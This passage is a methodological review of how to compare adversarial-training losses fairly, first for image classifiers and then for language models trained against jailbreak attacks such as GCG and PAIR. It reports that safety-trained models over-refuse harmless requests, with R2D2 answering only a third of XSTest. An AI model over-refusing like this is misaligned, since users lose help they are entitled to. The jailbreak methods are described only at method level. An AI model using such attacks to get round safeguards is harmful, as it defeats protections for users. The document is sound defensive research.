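With $\tau = 0.995$, the copy of the weights is an average over roughly the last 200 steps, or half an epoch at the batch size used. The copy replaces the ordinary weights only at test time, so training does not change, and averaging takes almost no extra computation. Without extra data, values of $\tau$ from 0.995 to 0.999 raised robust accuracy by 1.3 to 1.5 points, while switching from PGD-AT to TRADES raised it by 1.1.

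The averaged network also stayed close to its peak for about 25 epochs, so the choice of checkpoint matters less. With ordinary weights, an evaluator who tests only occasionally can miss the best checkpoint.

The next table compares this with other changes to the same baseline, a WRN-28-10 trained only on CIFAR-10 images:

| Change to PGD-AT | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half a million extra images | +7.6 |
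| Larger network (WRN-34-20) | +2.1 |
| Weight averaging, $\tau$ from 0.995 to 0.999 | +1.3 to +1.5 |
| MART loss | +1.1 |
| TRADES loss | +1.1 |
| Training limit of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 | +1.0 |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | +0.9 |
| SiLU, a smooth activation function | +0.6 |
| AutoAugment | −0.4 |
| 400 epochs instead of 200 | −0.6 |
| Smoothly falling (cosine) learning rate | −3.3 |
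| No weight decay | −5.1 |

The baseline score is an average over ten runs, but for most other rows, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on held-out images. This selection could inflate a result by about 0.1 points.

Several changes unrelated to the loss have effects about as large as the gain from TRADES. A paper that combines a new loss term with weight averaging and bigger batches could report a two-point improvement from the term even if the term has no effect.

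Tack and colleagues found that AutoAugment raised accuracy under PGD by ten points at the end of training, but Gowal and colleagues, who used early stopping, found that it lowered robust accuracy slightly. Although the networks and attacks also differed, a likely explanation is that AutoAugment mainly prevents robust overfitting, which early stopping already avoids. An added loss term could work the same way, in which case its gain would be large against a fully trained baseline and small against an early-stopped one.

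Gowal and colleagues disagree with Rice and colleagues about the loss functions themselves. They found that TRADES beat early-stopped PGD-AT by 1.1 points without extra images and by 1.0 with them, though clean accuracy fell by 2.1 and 2.6 points. MART was 1.1 points ahead of PGD-AT without extra images and 0.2 behind with them. Tack and colleagues had found MART slightly behind in both of their comparisons, so whether it helps seems to depend on the setup. Weak attacks also continued to overestimate MART's robustness. One large MART network scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under the full evaluation.

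Changing how TRADES generates its training images affected accuracy almost as much as using TRADES at all. Gowal and colleagues kept the TRADES loss but ran the training attack on cross-entropy instead of the divergence. Accuracy rose from 51.91% to 52.76% without extra images and fell from 59.45% to 58.98% with them.

### More data and larger networks

The extra images in the table come from a large collection of small web photographs. They have no reliable labels, so a normally trained classifier labels them. How the images are selected and used also affects robust accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues selected a new set of the same size with a different classifier, robust accuracy rose by a further 0.7 points, and filling 70% of each batch with extra images instead of 50% added 0.95 points.

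Since then, image generators have largely replaced web photographs as the source of extra data, and the amounts have grown enormously. The following models all use TRADES as their training loss. The scores are the best known robust accuracies listed by RobustBench in April 2026:

| Model | Network | Extra images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES, 2019 | WRN-34-10 | None | 53.08% |
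| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-34-20 | None | 56.82% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | Web photographs | 65.87% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023 | WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated | 67.31% |
| The same, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

The last model leads the leaderboard, more than 20 points above the original TRADES model. Both use the same kind of loss, so none of the gap comes from a new loss function. Data and model size explain only part of it, because the newer models also use weight averaging and other refinements.

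Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built the leading model by following the 2023 recipe, with a TRADES coefficient of $\beta=5$, and scaling it more efficiently. They first trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, then fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

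$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $\beta$ is an exponent unrelated to the TRADES coefficient. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on how realistic the generated images are. Adding weights shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but neither reduces $E'$. By using the formula to balance network size against dataset size, they beat the previous best result by about a point with the same training compute and a network a third of the size.

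Their formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that people also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some perturbations change what the picture appears to show. But they used the same loss in every run, so the fit doesn't show whether a different loss would have the same limit or reach it with less compute.

### Evidence on losses at scale

The second entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list adds an operator called MeanSparse to the leading network after training. MeanSparse isn't a loss term, but it is the most recent addition near the top of the list. The entry scored 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, higher than any other model on the list. An attack adapted to the operator lowered this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% that the network scores without it. The other MeanSparse entry on the list fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, also below the 71.07% of its underlying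 network.

Two entries come closest to testing a loss at this scale, since both use a WRN-28-10 and 20 million generated images. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, a 2024 paper that modifies the divergence term, scores 67.73%, and the 2023 recipe with ordinary TRADES scores 67.31%. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, the corresponding entries with 50 million images score 39.18% and 38.77%, respectively.

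Both differences are about 0.4 points, which is close to the sampling error of a single score on 10,000 images. A small real gain is more plausible because both are in the same direction. Clean accuracy was 0.3 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 higher on CIFAR-100. The comparisons match the network and the number of images, but the leaderboard doesn't record weight decay, schedule or amount of tuning, and any of these could produce a difference of 0.4 points.

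A loss term could matter less as data grows, because extra data already reduces robust overfitting. Gowal and colleagues' results only partly support this. With extra images, MART's gain disappeared and the gain from weight averaging fell by half, to at most 0.7 points, but the gain from TRADES hardly changed.

### When a shared recipe is unfair

A comparison can be unfair even when every method uses the same settings. The new loss may need a different learning rate or weight decay from the baseline, and a recipe that researchers have refined for PGD-AT over several years will favour PGD-AT. Pang and colleagues similarly point out that poor settings in a published model can make a good method look worse than it is. TRADES, for example, scored about a point higher with a higher weight decay than the original model used.

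MART's published score understated its robustness by more. The published model, a WRN-28-10 trained with extra data, scores 56.29% on RobustBench. Gowal and colleagues trained a MART network with the same architecture and extra images, and it scored 58.25%. They also trained a PGD-AT network that scored 58.41%, so better settings helped MART but didn't give it an advantage over PGD-AT.

Testing every candidate with the same settings can make some look much worse than they are. Pang and colleagues tested several activation functions in place of the usual ReLU. They found that four did much worse with the default weight decay of 0.0005 and had to use 0.00005 for those. The best settings can also change with scale, even when the loss stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at each dataset size and used 0.3 for up to 10 million images but 0.1 for 300 million.

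Tuning each method separately creates a different problem, because the method that gets more attempts has more chances to do well. On the WRN-34-10, Pang and colleagues tried nine configurations of PGD-AT and five of TRADES. The best PGD-AT network scored 53.01% and the best TRADES network scored 53.88%, a gap of 0.9 points. The best PGD-AT network used label smoothing, which they didn't try with TRADES, so the gap might have been larger if they had tuned both methods equally.

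Gowal and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they changed the perturbation limit used in training. The test limit was always 8/255:

| Training limit | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.80% | 51.91% |
| 8.8/255 | 51.65% | 52.80% |
| 9.6/255 | 51.81% | 52.50% |

They report that PGD-AT can close the gap to TRADES with a larger training limit. This is true if TRADES stays at 8/255, in which case its lead shrinks to 0.1 points. But in their results, TRADES also improves at 8.8/255. With each loss at its best limit, TRADES leads by 1.0 points, almost the same as the 1.1 at the original setting.

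## How should a new loss term be compared with its baseline?

A comparison between PGD-AT and TRADES can depend on whether one method or both may choose the training limit. Researchers should make choices like this before seeing any test results. A sound order is:

1. Write down the claim and the threat model.
2. Train the version with $\lambda = 0$ in the same code.
3. Give both sides the same number of training runs for tuning.
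4. Choose $\lambda$, the other settings and the checkpoint with one stated attack on held-out training images.
5. Retrain the chosen settings with several seeds, and run the final attack once on the test images.
6. Release the code and the weights.

Much of this follows the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues, who warn against applying their checklist mechanically because a completely ineffective defence could pass every item, while PGD-AT, one of the strongest defences they knew of, fails at least one.

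### The claim

Carlini and colleagues ask for a claim that an experiment could contradict. One such claim is that the new term raises a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least one point, with perturbations limited to 8/255, without lowering clean accuracy. "The term improves robustness" is too vague. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) credits fixed perturbation limits, shared datasets and public leaderboards with making results on images more reliable after years of quickly broken defences.

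The claim should also name one main result. A paper that uses four attacks on three datasets makes twelve comparisons. If the term does nothing and the comparisons are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one reaches the usual 5% significance level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's correction for this problem. With twelve comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. The correction works only if it covers every comparison the researchers ran. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on choosing which images to label, sets a good example by reporting all seven of its original robustness comparisons, although none established an improvement.

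### The run with λ = 0

The $\lambda = 0$ version should keep everything else in the new method, including its augmentations and weight averaging. If setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves something other than PGD-AT, as it does for TRADES, the comparison needs PGD-AT as a second baseline.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods, mostly single-step ones, in one codebase with the same networks, schedule and augmentations. Its results show that one unmatched setting can change which method scores higher. On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT scored 44.33% under AutoAttack without weight averaging and 50.49% with it. GAT, a single-step method with an added loss term, scored 49.15%, which is 4.8 points above the first baseline and 1.3 points below the second.

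### Equal tuning budgets

Identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison. Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing favour no method if every method uses them. But weight averaging raised their PGD-AT score by 6.2 points, while Gowal and colleagues gained at most 1.5 points from it. If its benefit depends so much on the training recipe, it may also depend on the loss.

Published settings can fail badly on a new dataset. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, propose a single-step method that adapts its step size, and compare it with earlier methods using one published configuration for each. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the results under AutoAttack were:

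| Network | TRADES | SORA |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 48.28% | 35.54% |
| ResNet-18 | 18.64% | 38.94% |

On the ResNet-18, TRADES scored exactly 18.64% with or without an attack, and the score did not vary between runs, so the network had almost certainly learned to predict the same class for every image. SORA's 20-point lead there is over a baseline that failed to train, and a small search over learning rates or coefficients might have fixed the baseline.

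The search should include the learning rate as well as $\lambda$, because an added term can change the size of the training steps, and a badly matched learning rate can lower accuracy under attack. When Pang and colleagues increased the batch size from 128 to 512 on a WRN-34-10 but kept the learning rate at 0.1, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 56.60% to 50.17%. Increasing the learning rate in proportion to the batch size raised it to 55.49%.

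Papers often match some settings across methods but tune others only for the new method. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay for every method, which is better than copying scores from other papers. But it tunes the new term's coefficient on a validation set and leaves the other methods' remaining settings at their published values.

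A simple remedy for unequal tuning is to give the baseline as many training runs as the new method. If the new method is trained with five values of $\lambda$ at two learning rates, the baseline also gets ten runs, perhaps with five weight decays at the same two learning rates. A group that can't do that many runs should cut the search for its own method first, because tuning the new method poorly can only make its gain look too small.

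### Choosing on held-out images

If ten values of $\lambda$ produce equally robust networks, their test scores will still differ by chance. Gowal and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.23 points among PGD-AT runs that differed only in the seed. The best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing $\lambda$ on the test images produces a false gain of about 0.35 points. With 1,000 test images instead of 10,000, the chance variation is about three times as large and the false gain is about 1.1 points.

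Choosing the best seed can also exaggerate the benefit of a new loss term. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that the seed alone could change accuracy by half a percentage point. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test* (2023) argues that such differences are almost entirely noise from the finite test set, so a network with a lucky seed is no better on new images. Both papers studied ordinary training. In adversarial training, some seeds do produce a less robust network, as happened with TRADES.

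Choosing $\lambda$ on held-out images removes this bias from the final score. With only 1,000 held-out images, the search will sometimes pick the wrong $\lambda$, which makes the method somewhat less robust but doesn't inflate its test result. Each training run also produces many checkpoints, and the choice between them needs to be made on held-out images too.

The attack used to select checkpoints also affects the comparison. The Pan and Yao benchmark selected every checkpoint using ten-step PGD on held-out images. On the test images, SSAT, a single-step method, scored 52.40% under ten-step PGD but 38.33% under AutoAttack. FreeAT, which reuses each gradient computation to update both the image and the weights, scored 49.32% under PGD and 44.34% under AutoAttack. Selecting by PGD favours checkpoints that mask gradients, as in the unstable TRADES runs, so a short run of APGD on the targeted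 DLR loss would be safer.

Running the final attack once means not using its result to change training. A researcher who adjusts $\lambda$ after a disappointing test score has turned the test set into a validation set. Anyone may still attack the finished networks harder, provided that the baseline networks and those trained with the new term face the same attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image across all attacks, which avoids concluding only that each defence is better against a different attack.

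### Sampling error and the paired test

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the necessary statistics for language models, and they apply equally to images. If a network classifies a share $p$ of $n$ attacked images correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a measured accuracy is 0.95 percentage points at 10% accuracy on 1,000 images, and 0.5 points at 50% accuracy on 10,000 images. When two scores are reported separately, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

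Mosbach and colleagues tested logit pairing on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 test images. With half-attacked batches, they measured a gain of 3.2 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.7. The loss of 0.3 points with fully attacked batches has a standard error of 1.1, so it is compatible with a change of nearly two points in either direction.

A paired test is sharper because both networks face the same images. Some images are easy for both networks and some are hard for both, and neither kind contributes to the difference. The counts below are invented, but they add up to the scores that Pang and colleagues measured for PGD-AT (52.19%) and TRADES (53.83%) on a WRN-34-10:

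| | Baseline correct | Baseline fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Extension correct | 4,683 | 700 |
| Extension fooled | 536 | 4,081 |

The extension wins 700 images and loses 536, a net gain of 164 images or 1.64 points. Only these 1,236 images matter for the standard error:

$$\frac{\sqrt{(700+536)-(700-536)^2/10{,}000}}{10{,}000}\approx 0.0035$$

The standard error of the difference between the two scores is 0.35 points when results are paired by image, compared with 0.71 if the scores are treated as unrelated. Pairing helps as much as quadrupling the test set, and it narrows the 95% interval from between 0.3 and 3.0 points to between 1.0 and 2.3. The test requires each network's result on every image, so researchers should publish these results, a list of 10,000 ones and zeros per network, with the weights.

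### Several seeds

The paired test can establish that one trained network is more robust than another, but the claim is about the loss, and another run with the same loss would give a different network. Testing the claim therefore requires several training runs for both the new loss and the baseline. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points between runs, five runs of each give the difference in means a standard error of about 0.15 points.

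Some methods vary far more than this between runs. ELLE, which adds a penalty that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs in the Pan and Yao benchmark, with a standard deviation of 25.27. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. A paper with one seed would probably have reported a respectable result. The standard deviation was only 3.46 under ten-step PGD, so the weaker attack largely failed to reveal the problem.

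When five runs are tested on the same 10,000 images, the 50,000 results are not independent, because an image that is hard for one run is usually hard for the others. *CÆNL* makes this point about its own pooled predictions. Miller recommends averaging repeated answers to one question first, which here means averaging each image's result over the seeds before taking the paired difference. The resulting error covers the choice of images, and the spread between runs has to be reported beside it.

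*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) proposes comparing two methods by how often one would beat the other in a single run of each. In a matched comparison on a ResNet-18, TRADES gained 0.45 points. If that were the true difference and both methods had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, TRADES would win about 92% of the time.

### A gain or a move along the trade-off

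A term can raise robust accuracy by lowering clean accuracy, or the reverse, without improving what the training method can achieve overall. One way of making this trade is to stop each training attack soon after it fools the network. Pang and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18:

| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
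| Stopped early | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| Stopped early, later schedule | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |

The last row gains four points of clean accuracy. It loses 0.4 points of robustness when measured with PGD and 2.5 points when measured with AutoAttack. A trade-off plot therefore needs a strong attack as much as a single robustness score does.

The plot is made by training both methods at several settings and plotting each network's robust accuracy against its clean accuracy. For TRADES, the setting to vary is $\beta$. PGD-AT has no such coefficient, but its training limit or early-stopping rule can be varied instead. If the new method's curve lies above the baseline's, the term gives more robustness at the same clean accuracy. If the points fall on one curve, the term only provides another way to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, which the baseline already allowed. If the curves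 cross, the claim should be limited to the range where the term helps.

In the Pan and Yao benchmark, GAT had 2.7 points more clean accuracy and 1.3 points less robust accuracy than PGD-AT with weight averaging. It gained about two points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it lost, almost the same rate as between the first two rows of the table above. The recipes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that GAT lies above the baseline's curve. GAT's advantage is its training time, which was 41% of the baseline's.

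### Ablations

Carlini and colleagues recommend removing a defence's components and attacking what remains, and weakening any constant that supposedly makes attacks harder. For an added loss term, this means training with $\lambda = 0$ and with a range of smaller values of $\lambda$, then attacking each model. If robustness hardly changes as $\lambda$ falls to zero, the term is not responsible for it.

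A second ablation gives the baseline the same compute as the new method. If the method attacks two copies of each image, it uses about twice the compute of PGD-AT, so the baseline should get a larger batch, a wider network or a longer attack to match. In the Pan and Yao benchmark, training with the GradAlign penalty gave 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack after 5,612 seconds. N-FGSM, which has no penalty, scored 47.77% after 1,941 seconds. The difference of 0.2 points is smaller than the variation between runs of either method.

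A third control replaces the term with something simpler, such as logit squeezing, label smoothing or a larger weight decay, and tunes the replacement as carefully as the original. If a plain penalty on the logits does equally well, the paper's explanation of the term is probably wrong, even if the gain is real. A scrambled version of the term is also a good control. For a pairing loss, this would pair each attacked image with a random clean image instead of its own original.

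### What this costs a small laboratory

Pan and Yao needed 6,954 seconds, just under two hours, to train a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. If the new term adds no training time, ten tuning runs and five final runs each for the baseline and the new loss would take about 58 hours on the same hardware. A group with one GPU could manage this. On Tiny ImageNet, where a run took nearly eight hours, the same plan would take about ten days. The trade-off curves and ablations would take additional time.

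Hyperparameter tuning is the best place to save compute. Ideally, researchers would repeat the whole search for every final run, because its result depends partly on chance. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the search contributes about as much variance as the random starting weights. They propose searching once and then varying as much as possible between the final runs, including starting weights, data order, augmentation and the data split. Varying more of these at once brought the estimate closer to that of the ideal procedure, while using 1/51 of the compute. Because the search isn't repeated, a lucky result can still favour either the new loss or the baseline.

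Testing on fewer images is a poor way to reduce computation. If two networks' results differ on about 12% of images, as in the invented example, a paired test on 10,000 images has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.0 points. For the same chance with 1,000 images, the gain has to be 3.1 points, which is more than any matched gain of TRADES over PGD-AT. Dropping a dataset and narrowing the claim is better. Using a small network also greatly reduces computation, but the result may not hold for larger ones.

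Releasing a defence's trained weights saves other researchers work when they re-test it. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing a set of published defences as evaluating them. The released weights must come from the network that produced the published scores, and those weights were missing in the dispute over adversarial logit pairing. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

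## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained adversarially?

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a language model to refuse harmful requests under GCG, a gradient-based attack. GCG then succeeded on only 5.9% of the requests. *MixAT* (2025) tested the released model more widely. GCG still failed, but for 77.5% of the requests, at least one of seven tests drew a harmful answer. Much of the model's robustness to GCG did not carry over to other attacks.

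### What the loss contains

An image classifier should keep its label when the image changes slightly. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes a different aim for language models, which is to avoid harmful output whatever prompt asks for it.

Adversarial training can perturb the text, the embeddings (the vectors that represent each word or word piece) or the hidden activations that later layers compute. Attacking text is slow because it requires searching through discrete tokens. Embeddings and activations are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. But a perturbed vector usually doesn't correspond to any actual text, so this training helps only if the robustness carries over to real prompts.

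The loss usually has three terms. Write $\tilde x$ for an attacked harmful request, $y_r$ for a refusal and $y_h$ for a harmful continuation. R2D2, the method of Mazeika and colleagues, minimises

$$\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid\tilde x)}_{\text{toward}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log\big(1-p_\theta(y_h\mid\tilde x)\big)}_{\text{away}}\;+\;L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The toward term makes the refusal more likely, and the away term makes the harmful continuation less likely. $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the loss from ordinary training on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mazeika and colleagues found the model could end up refusing everything without this term. Such a model is like an image classifier that gives every picture the same label.

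### R2D2

R2D2 attacks the text with GCG. A single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights took 20 minutes on one GPU, so Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attacked requests and improved the attacks on a few of them at each training step. Training Mistral 7B this way took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with ordinary safety training. R2D2 was also more robust against every attack tried than Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. But the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which needs no gradients. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, R2D2 scored 6.0 and Mistral's own chat model 6.5.

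Neither Zephyr nor Llama 2 is a matched baseline. A matched baseline would be trained with the toward and away terms but without the attack. Without that baseline, the comparison can't separate the effect of training against GCG from the effect of learning to refuse.

### Perturbing embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), by Xhonneux and colleagues, replaces GCG with ten gradient steps on the embeddings. The attack looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes $y_h$ more likely, and the model then minimises

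$$-\alpha_t\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x+\delta)+\alpha_a\log p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta)-\alpha_u\log p_\theta(y\mid x_b)$$

where $x_b$ is a harmless request and $y$ its answer. The weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. By their count of forward and backward passes, training takes about 700 times less computation than R2D2.

Unlike R2D2's away term, CAT's has no lower bound. If the probability of the harmful continuation falls from 1% to 0.01%, R2D2's term falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, close to its minimum of 0, while CAT's falls from −4.6 to −9.2. Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT's term tended to dominate training until the model stopped answering harmless requests, so they added a cutoff, usually at −5.

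Results for this term conflict. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's form and could not get a model that was both robust and useful, but the latent method below uses it successfully. Hu and colleagues removed CAT's cutoffs and report better robustness. These studies used different models, data and usefulness terms, so their results don't show which form is best.

A second method, CAPO, needs no harmless data. It compares the trained model with the original model $p_0$:

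$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_r\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y_r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y_h\mid x)}$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the loss is lowest when $h=2$. Pushing the two replies further apart than that raises the loss, which discourages the model from learning to refuse everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested attacks on 40 harmful requests. For Mistral 7B, CAT lowered the GCG attack's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but the PAIR attack's rate fell only from 90% to 77.5%. For Phi-3-Mini, CAT lowered GCG's rate from 25% to 5%, while PAIR's stayed at 40%. When Phi-3-Mini was trained with CAPO instead, all three main attacks failed on every request. With only 40 requests, however, an attack that never succeeded could still have a true success rate of about 7%.

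They ran the matched comparison for CAPO. GCG's success rate against Gemma 2B fell by 52.5 points when training included an attack, but by only 2.5 points, or one request, when the same loss was used without one. The training attack therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain against GCG. Training with a single attack step lowered the success rate by 62.5 points, but they tested that model only against GCG. Single-step training of image classifiers has produced networks that resist one attack and fail against others, so the single-step model needs to be tested against other attacks too.

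Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power restricted their tuning, and they expect better settings to improve the trade-off. For their R2D2 baseline, they used the released model without retuning it.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations inside the network. In the version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the attack acts on four layers at once. If $f_\theta$ is the part of the network before the perturbation and $g_\theta$ the part after it, the attack minimises

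$$-\log P\big(y_h\mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)-\log\Big(1-P\big(y_r\mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big),\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

The model minimises the same expression with $y_h$ and $y_r$ swapped, plus a term for harmless requests. This term is either the ordinary training loss on good answers or a KL divergence that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

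This paper has the most informative baseline of the three from 2024. Refusal training uses the toward and away terms without any perturbation. The full method adds perturbations to both embeddings and activations. For Llama 3 8B, averaged over three seeds, the attack success rates were:

| Model | GCG | AutoPrompt | PAIR | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.7% | 15.1% | 8.9% | 63.8% |
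| Refusal training | 3.9% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| Full method | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounted for 84% of the total fall for GCG and 93% for AutoPrompt, another automated attack. A paper that compared only the first and last rows would have attributed the whole fall to adversarial training. By contrast, refusal training seems to have made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, but the perturbations lowered the rate by 11 points, far more than the variation between seeds.

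The full method used nine times as much computation as refusal training. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a good perturbation limit for the full method but don't describe an equal search for the baseline. They also tried an untargeted attack, which only pushes the model away from refusing. It gave similar or slightly worse robustness under most attacks, and much worse robustness under GCG and one other attack.

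### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*MixAT* combines two kinds of training attack. It first rewords the harmful request, then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. It uses the same three-part loss.

Hu and colleagues also keep CAT's loss and change the data. They argue that a fixed set of harmful requests covers too little of what people might write, and that models trained on one remain vulnerable to simple rewordings and translations. A second language model generates varied requests $x$ that fit a given harmful reply $y_h$, and training minimises

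$$\mathbb{E}_{y_h,\,x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_b}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x_b)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_b)\big)\big]$$

Their comparison is the fairest of this group. They tuned every setting on the CAT baseline, reused those settings for the new method, and gave all the trained models the same number of updates and optimiser settings. They report considerably higher robustness than earlier methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. One weakness is that the same automated judge selects their training prompts and scores the final test.

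They also prove that if the loss never exceeds $M$ in size and the generated requests are within an average distance $\varepsilon$ of the real ones, the training risk differs from the true risk by at most $2M\varepsilon$. Removing CAT's cutoffs makes this bound less reassuring, because the away term then has no lower limit and $M$ could be very large.

Other work, with results reported by each method's own developers, tries to reduce the data or computation that latent training needs, or to broaden it. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) argues that LAT needs over 150,000 training examples and can badly damage usefulness, and claims comparable robustness from a thousandth of the data by training on personality traits. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation, but tests only classifiers built from language models,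 not models that write free text. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains the model to keep refusing after the internal directions that previously produced its refusals are removed. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) drops the fixed harmful target and reports better robustness without excessive refusal.

### What wider tests found

*MixAT* comes closest to an independent re-test of the 2024 methods, although it also proposes a competing method. It counts a request as broken if any of seven tests succeeds, which is how AutoAttack combines its attacks. These are its results for Zephyr 7B. The last column is the share of requests the model answered in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

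| Model | GCG | PAIR | Any of seven | MMLU | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 56.2% | 98.8% |
| R2D2, released | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 56.1% | 33.6% |
| CAT, released | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| LAT with KL term, retrained | 45.0% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 55.4% | 93.2% |
| LAT with ordinary training term, retrained | 20.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 22.9% | 38.4% |
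| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 55.8% | 74.0% |

MixAT's lead over the others is far too large to be chance, even if each score is based on 40 requests, as the 2.5-point steps between scores suggest. But its developers made most of their design choices on Zephyr, which favours their method, and one of the seven tests uses the kind of rewording that MixAT trains on.

The two LAT rows differ mainly in the loss term for harmless requests. One version barely resists attack, while the other resists better but scores below 25% on MMLU, a four-choice test where guessing scores 25%. This term can evidently matter as much as the adversarial part of the loss. Poor tuning could also explain the results, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their jailbreak defence on Llama models. On Llama 3 8B, the LAT model they released had a worst-case attack success rate of 40.0%, against 67.5% for the one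 that MixAT's developers retrained. A poorly reproduced baseline can therefore exaggerate a competing method's advantage with language models, as it can with image models.

Even individual scores are hard to reproduce. For the released R2D2 model under PAIR, *MixAT* reports 7.5%, while Xhonneux and colleagues give 40% in their text and 60% in their table. For CAT on Zephyr, *MixAT* reports 42.5% and Xhonneux and colleagues report 10%. CAT is therefore much less robust to PAIR than R2D2 in *MixAT*, but much more robust in the results from Xhonneux and colleagues.

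### Excessive refusal

If adversarial training makes an image classifier robust but useless, its clean accuracy will be low. The usual benchmarks for language models can fail to detect this problem. R2D2, for example, scored within 0.1 points of the undefended model on MMLU but answered only a third of the harmless XSTest requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent use of the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation. Evaluators normally leave it out when they run MMLU but include it when they test robustness, so they are in effect testing two different models. With the template on, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, CAT on Zephyr refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

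They also found that the models had partly learned to refuse a style of writing. The harmful training requests were mostly short commands, and R2D2 also refused harmless commands such as "Tell me a story". It answered 42.5% of 40 harmless requests in that style.

A robustness score should therefore be reported with a refusal score measured in the same chat format. MixAT answered more XSTest requests than CAT on Zephyr (74.0% against about 50%) but fewer on Llama 3 8B (40.0% against 48.4%).

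### Judges that make mistakes

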